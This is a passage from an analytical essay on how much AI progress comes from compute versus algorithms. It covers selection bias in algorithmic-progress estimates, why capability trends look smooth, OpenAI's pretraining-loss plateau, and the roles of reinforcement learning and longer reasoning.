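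The share due to algorithms is smaller when the starting model is more recent. It is 22 to 44% for pairs that start from the RNN, 10 to 18% from the LSTM, and 5 to 13% from the 2018 Transformer. This is probably because scaling sped up, which Epoch AI dates to around 2018. The smaller share is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the formula assumes a constant rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues let that rate change at a chosen year, it was usually slightly faster afterwards.

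A newer division avoids the problem of order by assumption. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with this formula:

ln[score/(1 − score)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The score is from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The period term captures methods that everyone shares, the developer term captures a company's own methods, and the model term is whatever remains. Because the terms are added together, their order doesn't matter.

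Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, the left side of the formula rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developers' own methods 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. By this count, compute explains more than the whole improvement. In the same formula, compute contributed −1.4 for the smallest models that score at least 15%, because their compute fell about 50-fold, and better methods made up the difference.

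The result for the best models depends on using one slope for every model. For major developers' models, Mertens and colleagues also estimated separate slopes of 1.10 below the median compute and 0.47 above it. With a slope of 0.47, compute would contribute only 1.7 of the 2.5. The training compute of GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, although compute still dominated when they excluded models with such estimates.

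### Inputs that rose together

Every one of these divisions needs an estimate of what each input does by itself, and the historical record is a poor source for it. Imagine that every model used exactly four times as much compute as the previous year's, and that the logarithm of the loss fell by 0.10 a year. A simple formula for this is

ln L = constant − s × ln C − m × year

where s is the effect of compute and m is the effect of better methods. Since ln C rises by 1.39 a year, the data reveal only that 1.39s + m = 0.10. Compute could explain everything (s = 0.072, m = 0) or nothing (s = 0, m = 0.10). To separate them, an analyst needs models that used unusually much or unusually little compute for their date.

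Real datasets contain some such models, but not many. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, neither the yearly gain in parameter efficiency nor that in data efficiency is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, one estimate tended to rise as the other fell, and their sum was positive in about 95% of the resamples. The data are therefore good evidence that methods improved, but not of how much of the improvement came from each kind of efficiency.

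### Whitfill's correction

Estimates that rely on the unusual models can also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that companies choose how much compute and text to use partly based on how good their methods are. The fit underestimates algorithmic progress if companies with better methods also use more text, because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, and overestimates it if better methods let companies use less text.

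The error can be large in either direction. Whitfill simulated data in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of text and the hidden quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate of algorithmic progress is too high. Training experiments that hold methods fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the historical fit gives 0.04. The rate is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

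Gundlach and colleagues treat this correction as a roughly tenfold cut in the 22,000-fold total, but Whitfill's formula divides the growth rate, which reduces the total far more over nine years. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10.0, and a ninth of that corresponds to a total gain of only threefold. That is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach's group measured between an LSTM and a modern Transformer at small scale, so the full correction is hard to believe.

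The two exponents are not directly comparable either. The experimental exponent describes how the data term shrinks in a formula that also includes an irreducible loss, while the historical formula has no irreducible loss. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, 1% more text at Chinchilla's scale lowers the whole loss by only about 0.014%, so a formula without an irreducible loss should produce a small exponent. However, Ho and colleagues reported similar exponents after adding an irreducible loss, though it was poorly estimated. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and lists other possible reasons for the gap only in general terms.

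The general objection is more convincing than the specific number. It applies to almost any estimate that relies on the models companies chose to build. Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding events that changed a company's compute without changing its methods. A late delivery of chips might be such an event.

### The comparison with economic growth

Economists have long divided growth in a similar way. In growth accounting, a method associated with Robert Solow, they subtract the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output and call the remainder technology. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1.5%, with weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour. The two inputs then contribute 1 percentage point each, which leaves 1 point for technology. This remainder, the Solow residual, includes everything the economist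 did not measure.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, divided the credit for AI's productivity gains between compute and algorithms. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed work tasks, most of them with help from one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by about 8%, a fall of 0.083 in its natural logarithm. A tenfold increase in training compute went with a fall of 0.061, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so compute accounted for 0.048 of the yearly fall. Merali calls the remaining 0.035 the "Solow residual of AI production". The paper's headline split is 56% compute and 44% algorithms.

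The split is uncertain. If compute had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this large about 31% of the time. The 56% attributed to compute also comes from a comparison that does not adjust for release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of that 56% may be due to better methods.

Growth accounting suits an economy better than it suits AI for two reasons. First, economists can take the weights for capital and labour from their shares of national income, under some assumptions about competition. Researchers have no comparable market data for compute, so they have to estimate its weight from the same historical record they are trying to explain, in which the inputs changed together. Second, an economy's inputs change by only a few percent a year, so the interaction between them within each year is small. Training compute has grown several-fold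 a year, which is fast enough that the order in which the inputs are counted affects how much credit each receives, even over a single year.

The standard method also assumes that technology multiplies output by the same factor whatever the inputs are. Cunningham and colleagues liken algorithmic progress to the Solow residual but warn that this model is wrong when gains depend on scale. The AI residual also includes purchased inputs such as expert-written answers, so calling all of it "algorithms" is like counting unmeasured machinery as technology.

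### Questions with definite answers

Estimating the effect of a specific change doesn't require dividing the credit among the inputs. In the opening example, the model would have gained 1 point instead of 10 if compute had stayed at its old level, and 4 points if the algorithm had not changed. Holding back compute therefore reduces the gain by 9 points, and holding back the algorithm reduces it by 6. Both figures are correct, but they aren't shares of the gain. They add up to 15 points, more than the whole gain, because each includes the 5 points that needed both changes.

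Such questions can be answered directly with the scaling laws. With a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute, the same methods and the best split between parameters and tokens, the refitted constants predict a loss of about 2.05 instead of 1.97. A developer can estimate the gain from 10% more compute or 10% more efficiency in the same way. For changes that small, the interaction between them is usually negligible, so the developer can decide where to spend money by comparing each gain with its price.

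Questions about history require more assumptions. If a company is limited to 10^22 FLOP per training run, we could assume that its researchers still find every method they actually found, or that they find fewer because they have less compute for experiments. In the online discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter used the published shares to argue that a permanent ban on larger training runs would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI. Another replied that comparing old and new methods on different hardware helps with forecasting but is not a causal model of research.

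*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) addresses a better-specified question. It uses OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own forecasts to 2030 to estimate how much a slowdown in that spending would delay growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The estimated delay depends on the model of research used, but it has a clear meaning, unlike a percentage of the credit.

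## Why total progress can look smooth when one input is held back

Charts of AI progress often look like straight lines, even over periods when developers struggled with one of the inputs. The usual explanation has five parts. Performance follows the logarithm of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so one slow input only partly slows the total. Developers shift their effort to whichever input is cheapest to extend. The gains from many small innovations average out, and new methods take over as the gains from old ones level off. The frontier, meaning the best model from any developer at a given date, doesn't show when one company stalls. Finally, the choice of an index or a logarithmic axis can be enough to straighten a curve.

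Only the shift of effort and the arrival of replacement methods make up for a missing input. The other mechanisms would make a chart look smooth even if nothing had made up for it.

### The arithmetic of a partial slowdown

Suppose that reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power −0.05. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, the yearly fall is

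1 − (c × a)^−0.05

The first row of the table uses growth rates close to the historical estimates, fourfold for compute and threefold for algorithms.

| Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Yearly fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 11.7% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 8.6% |
| No growth | 3 times | 3 times | 5.3% |
| 4 times | No growth | 4 times | 6.7% |

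When compute only doubles, its growth rate halves on a log scale, but total progress slows by only 28% (ln 2 / ln 12). After three years, the company is about ten months behind where it would have been. The exponent doesn't affect this proportion. With an exponent of 0.15, which the Hoffmann formula implies, the yearly falls would be 31% and 24%, and the slowdown would still be 28%.

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute. But researchers need compute for experiments, so a chip shortage might slow algorithmic progress too. If the shortage also halved the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency on a log scale, from a factor of 3 to about 1.7 a year, the loss would fall by 6.0% a year. Total progress would then slow by half, the same proportion as compute growth.

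### Moving effort to the cheapest input

Under the multiplicative formula, doubling compute and doubling algorithmic efficiency have the same effect, so a company should choose whichever costs less. If doubling compute costs $1 billion and doubling efficiency costs $1.5 billion, the company buys chips. If a shortage raises the price of those chips to $2 billion, it hires researchers instead. Progress becomes more expensive, but it slows less than it would if the company kept buying chips.

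Developers have made at least one large shift of this kind. Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that AI companies were still refining pretraining but had concentrated on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. They credited that compute with major gains in capability.

Some people in the industry expect such shifts if anyone restricts an input. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, lists drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of them: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Both are predictions, and no company has yet worked under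 such a limit.

A newly favoured input can also grow unusually fast for a while because it starts small. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the company increases that amount tenfold a year while total compute quadruples. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 39% in four years. Soon after that, its compute can't grow faster than the total, because there is little left to take from pretraining. A shift of effort can therefore hide a shortage for a few years, but not indefinitely.

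### Many small gains, and old methods giving way to new ones

Whether innovations average out depends on how many there are. Suppose an average year brings 25 independent innovations and each raises efficiency by 4.5%, so that together they triple it. The number will vary by chance, typically between 20 and 30 a year. If compute quadruples every year, the reducible loss then falls by between 10.7% and 12.6% a year, a range too narrow to notice on most charts.

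Now suppose that there is one innovation a year on average, and that each multiplies efficiency by 3. About 37% of years have none, and about 26% have two or more. The loss falls by 6.7% in a year with none, 11.7% in a year with one and 16.4% in a year with two. The average gain in efficiency on a log scale is the same as before, but the chart is visibly uneven.

The NanoGPT speedrun has had both gradual and sudden gains. Its first 77 records made training 31 times faster, an average gain of about 4.6% per record. In October 2026, a single entry made it six times faster. Innovations at large companies can also arrive in batches instead of independently. *gw's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

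Replacing old methods with new ones also smooths progress. A method typically brings slow gains at first, then fast ones, then very little. Suppose a new method starts every year, each eventually adds 10 points to some score, and each takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. The overlapping gains then add up to almost exactly 10 points a year. If going from 10% to 90% takes just under 11 months instead, the rate swings between about 7 and 13 points a year, because one method's gains are nearly over before the next method's gains speed up.

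Total progress stays smooth only if new methods arrive as the gains from old ones level off. Companies search harder when that happens, but they may not find a replacement in time. The move to reasoning models, the best-documented replacement in recent years, changed the slope of the whole trend instead of continuing it smoothly.

### The frontier joins different companies' progress

Epoch AI fits its frontier trend only to models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on release. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. The trend for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Progress was roughly linear in each period, with a sharp break between them.

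nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, argued in November 2026 that this line joins two separate accelerations. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, roughly doubling their rate of improvement, and for a while OpenAI set nearly all the records. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. Their own rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and because it had been somewhat higher than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then caught up and took over the frontier. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not speed up twice.

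Epoch AI's table of scores broadly supports this account. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models that set records, and Google and Anthropic made the other three. The rates below are based on each company's best score at the start and end of a period.

| Company | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
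| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's models gained almost 8 points in the five weeks between its two periods, from GPT-4o to o1-mini. Anthropic's rate, by contrast, rose only slightly, from about 12 points a year before October 2024 to 13.5 over the following year.

Rates calculated from two endpoints are rough. GPT-4's June 2023 version scores 4 points lower than its March version, and starting from the June version raises OpenAI's early rate from 2 points a year to 6. Anthropic's recent rate falls from 22 points a year to 18 if the period runs to mid-August 2026, because the company set no new record after June. Anthropic's late acceleration is therefore plausible, but its rate may have somewhat less than doubled.

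When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it scored 162.5, less than a point above a trend line set mostly by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's acceleration left no visible mark on the frontier. Slow periods can disappear in the same way. Google's best score rose by only 4 points between November 2025 and August 2026, from 153.1 to 157.1, while the frontier rose by more than 9. (Most of Google's releases in those months were from its smaller Flash line, so the gap may say more about what it chose to release than about what it could build.)

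A frontier line plots the best model from any developer, which smooths out individual stalls only if they happen at different times. If every developer runs short of chips or text in the same year, picking the best model doesn't smooth out the shortage's effect.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why Anthropic sped up. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account for most of the increase.

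Outsiders can't easily check this, since METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of Anthropic's models and trend lines, and prefers to read it as a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster pace came from a late start on reinforcement learning, it should level off once that method matures, whereas AI research assistance could keep adding to it.

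### Testing for acceleration

The break in 2024 is awkward for the idea that progress is naturally smooth, so it matters whether it is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time
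- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They judged each curve by how well it forecast new data, not by how well it matched past data. They fitted it to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also tried four ways of preparing the data, partly to check that a company couldn't make progress look faster by releasing models more often.

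Progress accelerated on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across all three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. Reasoning brought a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times steeper. Several steadily accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so the test gives good evidence of a speedup but can't determine its exact shape.

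A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions differ from those that companies train for, because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them good targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the speedup may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. This fits the idea that companies moved their effort to reinforcement learning because it was a cheap input, since the gains appeared where it works best.

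It is less certain when progress sped up than that it did. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI thinks the faster trend began in early 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's newer trend lines can't confirm this because they sort models by type and don't estimate a date. If the speedup did begin in early 2024, reasoning models can't fully explain it.

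### Straight lines made by the measurement

A logarithmic axis makes slowdowns look small. Suppose compute quadruples every year for ten years, growing about a millionfold, and a chart covers that range. If compute only doubles in one of those years, its final value is half as large, but the line ends lower by just 5% of the chart's height, so a reader could easily miss the slowdown.

Fitting a trend line removes more detail. The record score on the capabilities index barely rose between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2, and February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. The line fitted to models without reasoning climbs 6 points over the same period. It passes 3 points below GPT-4's score, within that score's uncertainty range, and almost 3 points above Claude 3 Opus's, slightly outside its range. The plateau may have been a real pause or just measurement error, but it does not appear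 in the fitted line.

A real slowdown could also be hard to distinguish from noise for some time. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the 28% slowdown in the earlier example would reduce its growth from 14 points a year to about 10. After a year, the frontier would be about 4 points below its old trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record already reaches 3.7 points below the trend in January 2027, and it widens with time. The slowdown could therefore continue for about a year before an average new record fell outside the interval.

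The index's formula assumes an S-shaped curve, which sets the distances between models. On WeirdML, going from 50% to 60% adds 5 points, while going from 85% to 95% adds 15. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but it would space them differently. The constant rate of 14 points a year therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

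Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the leading models, and many recent ones cover mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning. If reasoning models improved most at these skills, an index built from those benchmarks could show a sharper acceleration than a broader set would. The time horizon and the mathematics index could have the same bias, so agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

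Individual scores also differ between sources. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss. Lorica gives their scores as 127 and 149, a gap of 22 points, while in Epoch AI's September 2026 data they are about 129 and 147, a gap of 18. A revision of the index may explain the difference. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian method, which Barry introduces in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better uncertainty estimates and compare models directly.

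Still, measurement can't fully explain the straight trend. The index's formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the scores to form a straight line over time. The index also shows a break in 2024, which it would have hidden if it straightened every curve.

### Where compensation runs out

The multiplicative formula allows any input to replace any other without limit. For training text, the scaling laws contradict this. Take a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and let compute quadruple every year. In one case the developer keeps the best split between parameters and tokens, and in the other there is no more text, so all the extra compute goes into a larger model. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, the reducible loss falls as follows:

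| Year | Text grows as needed | Text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 5.2% |

In the first year, the shortage reduces progress by only 2 percentage points, too little to show up in any benchmark index. By the fifth year, progress has slowed by three quarters, and the model's loss is approaching a minimum that a larger model cannot lower. Someone who looked only at the first two years might conclude that compute replaces text quite well.

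Better methods could postpone this. To keep up the original pace, they would have to make each token about twice as useful every year. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found with ensembles and strong weight decay would cover roughly two and a half years, if it carried over to this scale. Repeating the text would also help. But each is a one-time gain unless researchers keep finding more.

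The same reasoning applies to any inputs that are complements, as researchers and compute may be. A hard limit on one must eventually slow progress, but how soon is unclear because estimates of how well researchers can replace compute are too uncertain.

Another objection is that what looks like a steady stream of new methods may mostly be the effect of growing compute, since Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain to a few changes whose benefit depends on scale. By their fitted exponents, quadrupling compute raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of 1.7. If this is part of the threefold yearly improvement in the earlier example, only a factor of about 1.75 comes from elsewhere. A slowdown in compute then has a larger effect than in the first table. Loss falls by 7.3% a year instead of 8.6% when compute only doubles, and by 2.8% instead of 5.3% when it stops growing.

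Smooth progress in the past is weak evidence about what would happen under different conditions. If compute grew at a steady rate throughout the period, the record doesn't show what happens when that growth changes. On a logarithmic scale, a steady supply of chips and one big invention could produce the same straight line as a system in which every input can substitute for the others.

### Telling compensation from an artefact

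Evidence of real compensation has to come from a period when one input slowed and someone measured the others separately. Suppose a company's training compute stays flat for a year. With the figures from the first example, its reducible loss should fall by 5.3% if its methods keep improving at the usual threefold rate. A larger fall would mean that the company had compensated by improving its methods faster than before, and keeping the full 11.7% fall would require a twelvefold gain from methods alone. A smaller fall would mean that the improvement in its methods had depended on growth in compute.

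If a company responds to a shortage of one input, its spending on other inputs, or the gains from them, should grow faster after the shortage begins. If they were already growing that fast, the total stayed smooth by luck.

To check whether the smooth trend is an artefact, researchers could choose a fixed set of tests before the slowdown, give every test to every model and publish the raw scores. They could then follow one company's models instead of the frontier, rescale the scores with a different S-shaped curve, and leave out the newest benchmarks. If other inputs really made up for the one held back, the trend should stay smooth after all of these changes. If it bends when researchers follow a single company, the smoothness came from combining developers, and if it bends under a different curve, the smoothness came from the scale. The acceleration of 2024 needs the same checks, particularly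 on tasks that a program can't grade.

No company has published a record this complete. The closest is OpenAI's series of pretraining losses on one fixed set of code. Cotra and colleagues found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

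## When pretraining stalled and capabilities kept rising

Those two rates come from an uneven history. For almost three years, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved on the company's own test, while its finished models got much better. Then the loss on that test began to fall quickly, and the capability indices kept rising at about the same pace.

### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives approximate values. The last column converts each value into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token (a geometric average).

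| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% |

OpenAI's researchers had relied on this kind of test for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes its developers as calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" because the code is not public. They joked that a model is its loss on the company's code.

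Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The exception in between is GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scores about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4.5 is some evidence that larger training runs still lowered the loss during the plateau. Its developers conventionally raised the GPT number by one for every 100-fold increase in compute, so a half step would mean about a tenfold increase. OpenAI then went back to base models with roughly GPT-4's loss. The plateau was therefore probably due partly to OpenAI's choice of which networks to build on, since larger networks cost more to run and post-train.

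Methods may also have improved while the loss stayed flat. If they improved threefold a year, OpenAI could have kept the same loss for three years while cutting its training compute 27-fold. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the published chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP.

Cotra and Denain left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The later line is 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

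The earlier rate averages a sudden step and a plateau. Over three to four years, 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The ratio between the two rates also depends on how the analyst fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range for this ratio as roughly four to ten.

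### Anthropic's record

Kaplan responded on December 4, 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The two companies' loss values and slopes can't be compared directly because they come from different texts. Suppose half the tokens in one company's test are boilerplate that every model predicts almost perfectly. Those tokens add almost nothing to the loss, but they count in the average, so an improvement of 0.10 on the other half appears as only 0.05. A company that made the same progress but had no boilerplate in its test would seem to be improving twice as fast. A fair comparison would need a shared text that neither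 company had trained on, with the loss measured per byte.

### Reinforcement learning as a new use for compute

Kaplan credits large-scale reinforcement learning with big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index and almost no change in loss, Techkoll reports. In this kind of training, a model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 or 0. In one common version, the training program adjusts the parameters in the direction

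Σ (r_i − r̄) × ∇ log p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to its own i-th attempt, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p_i is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failed one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attempts don't change the model. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

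This training can use a great deal of compute. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N. For a model of Chinchilla's size, eight attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP. About 13 million such problems would use as much compute as Chinchilla's pretraining. A shortage of human text is less of a constraint because the model writes its own training text, but someone still has to supply the problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

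Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same number of points to the score. The company tracked the gains on competition mathematics, hard programming problems and fixing real software. It avoided distillation on principle, so the gains are unlikely to come from imitating a stronger model.

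Log-linear gains mean that steady progress requires exponentially growing compute, as in pretraining. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, and had almost done so for xAI's Grok 4. If the acceleration stopped there, it would permanently move the trend in METR's time horizon forward by less than a year.

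The slowdown this argument implies had not arrived by November 2026. KIberblick reports METR's estimate that the time horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about 7 months in METR's original estimate. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or something else, possibly renewed progress in pretraining, had replaced it as the driver of progress.

### Longer reasoning

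A network performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. When it writes out intermediate steps, it can use the result of one step in the next, so a long chain of reasoning allows more sequential computation than a short reply. The network can also detect a contradiction and try another approach.

A longer answer does not help if the model fills it with repetition, as a pretrained model might do with 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, so it strengthens behaviors such as checking a calculation. Compute spent on training therefore makes compute spent on longer answers more useful, but the training can only strengthen these behaviors if the answers are long enough to include them.

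A developer can also spend compute on several attempts in parallel. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

This helps only if the system can recognise the correct answer. Real attempts also often fail for the same reason, so the actual gain is smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 pro, which uses parallel computation. On more than 1,000 practical prompts, outside experts preferred its answers to those of GPT-5's ordinary reasoning mode 67.8% of the time, and it made 22% fewer major errors.

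It is hard to say how much each method contributed. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months.

### How much improvement came from outside pretraining

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the move to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At the historical growth rate of fourfold a year, an increase of that size would take about 20 months with chips alone.

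The capability index allows a rough check of the tenfold estimate. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, and if effective compute grew 12-fold a year in that period, a tenfold gain is worth 5 or 6 points. OpenAI's first reasoning models fit this fairly well, since o1-mini scored almost 8 points above GPT-4o. But the later o3 scores 18 to 22 points above GPT-4o, depending on the source, with about the same pretraining loss, and even 18 points implies far more than a tenfold gain. The estimate therefore seems to fit the introduction of reasoning better than the gains developers later made with it.

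Ivanov estimated the share for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. His sample ran from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and he fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + 6.9 × years

The coefficient b is the change in ECI associated with a change in loss, and 6.9 is the yearly gain in ECI when loss stays the same. That yearly gain is 52% of the open-weight frontier's pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

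He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after every model's training cutoff. The choice of text hardly affected the result. Restricting the sample to one developer had a larger effect, but the change was within the margin of error.

Post-training evidently accounted for a much larger share of OpenAI's gains during the plateau. Its models' score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 with little change in loss, so almost all of the gain must have come from something other than lower loss. Open developers were still lowering their loss in the period Ivanov studied, which may explain why they depended less on post-training.

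Ivanov concludes that a cap on pretraining loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, if his result carried over to leading companies. That estimate comes from a period without a cap, so it doesn't account for any shift of effort into post-training that a cap would encourage.

### Did the gains come from costlier answers?

If models improved mainly because companies let them write longer answers, progress should slow once the answers become too expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this practice, called inference scaling, drove much of the recent improvement, and that the hourly costs of some models are now close to those of human workers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite.

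A commenter on the Redwood article suggests comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also grows tenfold, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If it grows 30-fold, the AI becomes three times as expensive relative to a person each year, which can't continue for long. If it grows only threefold, the AI becomes cheaper relative to a person, even though a task at the horizon costs more than before.

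GPT-5 is evidence against the simplest version of Ord's argument. In OpenAI's tests, it outperformed o3 with 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, so longer outputs can't explain that improvement. Fewer tokens do not necessarily mean less computation, because a larger network needs more of it for each token. GPT-5 pro's results show that OpenAI could still get better answers by using more inference compute.

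Longer reasoning was clearly part of the jump in 2024, and at least some later gains came from using tokens better. Ivanov's estimate doesn't separate these two causes, because he held the loss constant but not the length of the answers. Longer reasoning also can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, because the test measures the base model's predictions without any written reasoning.

### How large was the fall in 2026?

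Knowing how much effective compute that fall represents helps in judging the explanations for it. The amount depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table uses the compute exponent of 0.15 from the Hoffmann formula, but the right value for OpenAI's models and code may differ.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
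|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times |
| 0.3 | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 21 times |
| 0.6 | 82 times |

Pachocki acknowledges the same uncertainty, according to KIberblick. Near the floor, a small improvement in loss would be a large advance. He expects further abilities that change the field to emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, so he presumably believes the floor is lower than that.

The model at 0.76 came more than three years after GPT-4. If effective compute had grown 12-fold a year over that period, it would have increased at least 1,700-fold, far more than the increase needed in any row of the table. So although the fall is steep compared with the plateau before it, OpenAI's average progress since GPT-4 does not look unusually fast.

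### Compute and two years of research

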